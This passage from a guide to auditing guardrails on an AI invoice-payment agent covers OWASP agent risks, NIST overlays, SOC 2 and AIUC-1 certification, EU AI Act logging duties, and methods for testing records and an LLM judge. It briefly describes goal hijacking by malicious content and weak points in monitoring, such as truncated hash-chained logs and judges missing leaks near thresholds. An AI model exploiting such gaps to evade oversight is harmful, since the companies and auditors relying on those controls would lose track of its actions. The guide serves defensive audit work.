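| Separate identity and decision records | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Accountability | Identification and Authentication, Audit and Accountability |

The risk names need some explanation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises Agent Goal Hijack as malicious content changing an agent's objectives. The mapping should make clear that Rule 1 stops a hijacked agent from paying a stranger but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

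The exercise is most useful for finding risks with no guardrail listed. Six of the ten OWASP risks named in Giskard (2025), a vendor's guide to the list, don't appear in the table: supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The company has controls for some of these, such as the tool registry and the agent's lack of a command line. Insecure communication between agents doesn't apply while there is only one agent, but it would if the company gave reading and paying to separate agents. For each of the six, the package should give a control or explain why there isn't one.

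### Where the standards stand in December 2026

NIST has no official mapping for agents yet. It is working on overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October, still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the only outline it offers for discussion covers predictive AI. Older documents call the project COSAiS, because NIST renamed it in October after an executive order told federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until NIST finishes the agent overlays, the company should label its mapping as its own.

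A supplier may offer certificates instead, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited body can certify the supplier's management system, but the standard doesn't target the agent's behaviour, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Accredited certification is also fairly new. The audit firm Sensiba reports that the accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for this standard in September 2024.

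SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, so a buyer should ask for Type 2. The buyer should also check whether the report covers "processing integrity", an optional part about whether processing is complete and accurate. The report lists controls that the supplier expects customers to run, and the buyer should read that list too. Even a good report may not mention prompt injection, because SOC 2 covers general controls.

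AIUC-1 is a newer certification for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. Zeltser describes annual audits with technical retests every quarter, which is an advantage for products whose models change often. But the standard doesn't define "AI agent", and the supplier chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers, so a certificate for a supplier's customer-service agent is little evidence about its invoice agent.

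AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that companies can buy once they are certified. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed. That gives them a reason to be strict, but only about losses their insurance covers.

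The certification is gaining acceptance. BSI offers audits of the operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance recognises certified organisations in its public registry. Neither the audits nor the registry listing removes the conflict of interest. A buyer should ask exactly which agent, model version, tools and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate.

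In the EU, the AI Act will impose logging and oversight duties on high-risk systems. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A listed system already on the market by the 2027 deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Separate rules apply to public authorities.

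An agent that pays vendors' invoices probably isn't high-risk, because the EU AI Act's list covers uses such as hiring, policing and individuals' credit scores. If the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants, the Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a company using such a system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 12 also requires the system to record events automatically, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev.

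The Act's text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, only requires the company to keep logs that are under its control. If a provider holds the logs, the company could comply and still have nothing to show an auditor, so its contract with the provider should guarantee access to them. Six months of logs also won't cover a yearly audit. The invoice company should keep its decision records for at least a year, plus the time the audit takes.

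### How an auditor tests the guardrails

An auditor starts with the design and asks whether the guardrail would limit the harm if it worked as described. The easiest method is to follow one invoice from the mailbox to the bank statement and find each control along the way. The auditor also compares the policy running on the payment service with the version the finance director approved, and finds out who could change either.

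The auditor should also check when the software makes each decision. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up. An attacker who compromises one component can then use account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. The invoice agent would have a similar flaw if the payment service loaded the vendor list each morning and kept paying an account removed from the list at noon.

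A sound design can still fail in use, so the auditor then tests how well the guardrails worked over a period, such as a quarter. This testing has three parts.

**Are the records complete?** The auditor repeats the company's morning comparison of payments with decision records, using a list obtained directly from the bank. Refused payments never reach the bank, so this comparison can't show whether a refusal's record is missing. To check that, the auditor needs the harness's own log. If the harness logged 13,240 payment requests and the decision records cover only 13,237, the company has to explain the other three.

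A valid hash chain doesn't prove that a log is complete, because the chain still passes its check if someone deletes the newest records. The company can address this by sending the latest hash to the auditor every day, so that the auditor can later check that the chain still includes it.

Complete records can still identify the wrong actor if staff share their logins with agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that this sharing is common across industries. The auditor should therefore look for payments made under a clerk's login faster than a person could make them, or at three in the morning.

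**Are the facts true?** The auditor picks a sample of payments and compares each recorded fact with its original source, such as the signed purchase order. If 60 randomly chosen payments contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The auditor should also check payments chosen for their risk, including every exception, every payment close to $20,000 and the first payment to each changed account. For Rule 4, the time between request and answer also matters, because a manager who approves a contract in two seconds has not read it.

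**Did the software apply the right rule?** For Rules 1 and 2, a program can replay every decision in minutes, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. The program loads the policy version named in each record, supplies the recorded facts and compares the resulting verdict with the recorded one. For Rule 2, the auditor should also recalculate each vendor's running total from the earlier records, in case the ledger has been adding it up wrongly.

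Replay covers only the guardrail's decision. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so running the agent again won't establish why it proposed a payment.

### What replay can't show about a judge

Suppose the judge for Rule 3 scored an email 0.24 in December, below the threshold of 0.30, so the software let it through. In June the auditor submits the same email to the same version of the judge and gets 0.31. The December record is still accurate, and the software applied the threshold correctly. The auditor has learned that the judge is inconsistent near the threshold, but not whether the email contained personal data. Two identical scores would show only that the judge was consistent on this email.

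Often the auditor can't run the comparison. The provider may have retired the model, and the company deletes blocked emails after 30 days to protect the people mentioned in them. The company should have a person label a sample of blocked emails each month, before they are deleted, and keep the labels.

Reading a random sample of the emails that got through won't reveal much about misses. At the rates on the control sheet, the judge allows about 2,300 emails a year, of which about one contains a leak. An auditor who reads 300 of them has roughly a 13% chance of finding it. Auditors can check for misses more efficiently by reading the emails that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and by running the judge on a labelled set that the builder has never seen.

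### What suppliers disclose

Much of this evidence has to come from suppliers, and few of them publish it. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 agents and invited the companies to correct what they found:

| Information | Agents with none documented, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Compliance standards, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 5 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Third-party safety testing | 23 |
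| Internal safety results | 25 |

Staufer and colleagues found the largest gaps in public safety information for business workflow agents, the category closest to the invoice agent. They found nothing public for 66% of the information they sought on these agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. For seven of the 13 workflow products, they found descriptions of guardrails that customers could choose to set up, but none of sandboxing.

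The figures measure disclosure, so they don't show that 25 agents are unsafe or untested. A supplier may share results privately with customers, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index also stops at the end of 2025. Still, buyers shouldn't expect to find test results on a supplier's website and should ask for them before signing a contract.

The comments to NIST suggest that the people who build and sell agents know about the gap. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, and several commenters called logging standards underdeveloped. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that official definitions of a security incident don't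 fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. An auditor who asks only for a list of break-ins would therefore miss an unwanted renewal made by such an agent. Docusign raised almost the same case, a $1 million renewal with no checkpoint.

Many of these comments came from suppliers and trade associations, which would benefit from familiar, voluntary rules, so they are not a survey of ordinary companies. The best figure on customers covers adoption rather than auditing. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of which said they were at least experimenting with agents.

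### Paperwork without protection

Mapping guardrails to frameworks may produce documents without making the agent any less dangerous. The Index offers some evidence for this, since suppliers were far more likely to document a compliance standard than a safety result. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing". Zeltser likewise warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society.

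The mapping for the invoice agent has the same weakness. It lists Rule 1 beside Agent Goal Hijack, and that line would look the same if Rule 1 were only a sentence in the prompt. A reviewer who relied on the mapping could approve an agent with no enforced guardrails.

Frameworks do help in other ways. The OWASP list includes six risks that the four rules don't address. General controls on who can change company records also protect the vendor list, which Rule 1 depends on. But neither Staufer and colleagues nor Zeltser compares losses at certified and uncertified suppliers, so they give no figure for how much protection a certificate adds.

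The company can make the mapping useful as evidence by linking each line to a test that fails when that line's guardrail is missing. The auditor can then check any line by switching off its guardrail in the test copy and running the test. If the test still passes, the line is not evidence that the guardrail works. A small company with one agent should first write the four control sheets and run these tests. It can leave the mapping until a customer or auditor asks for it.
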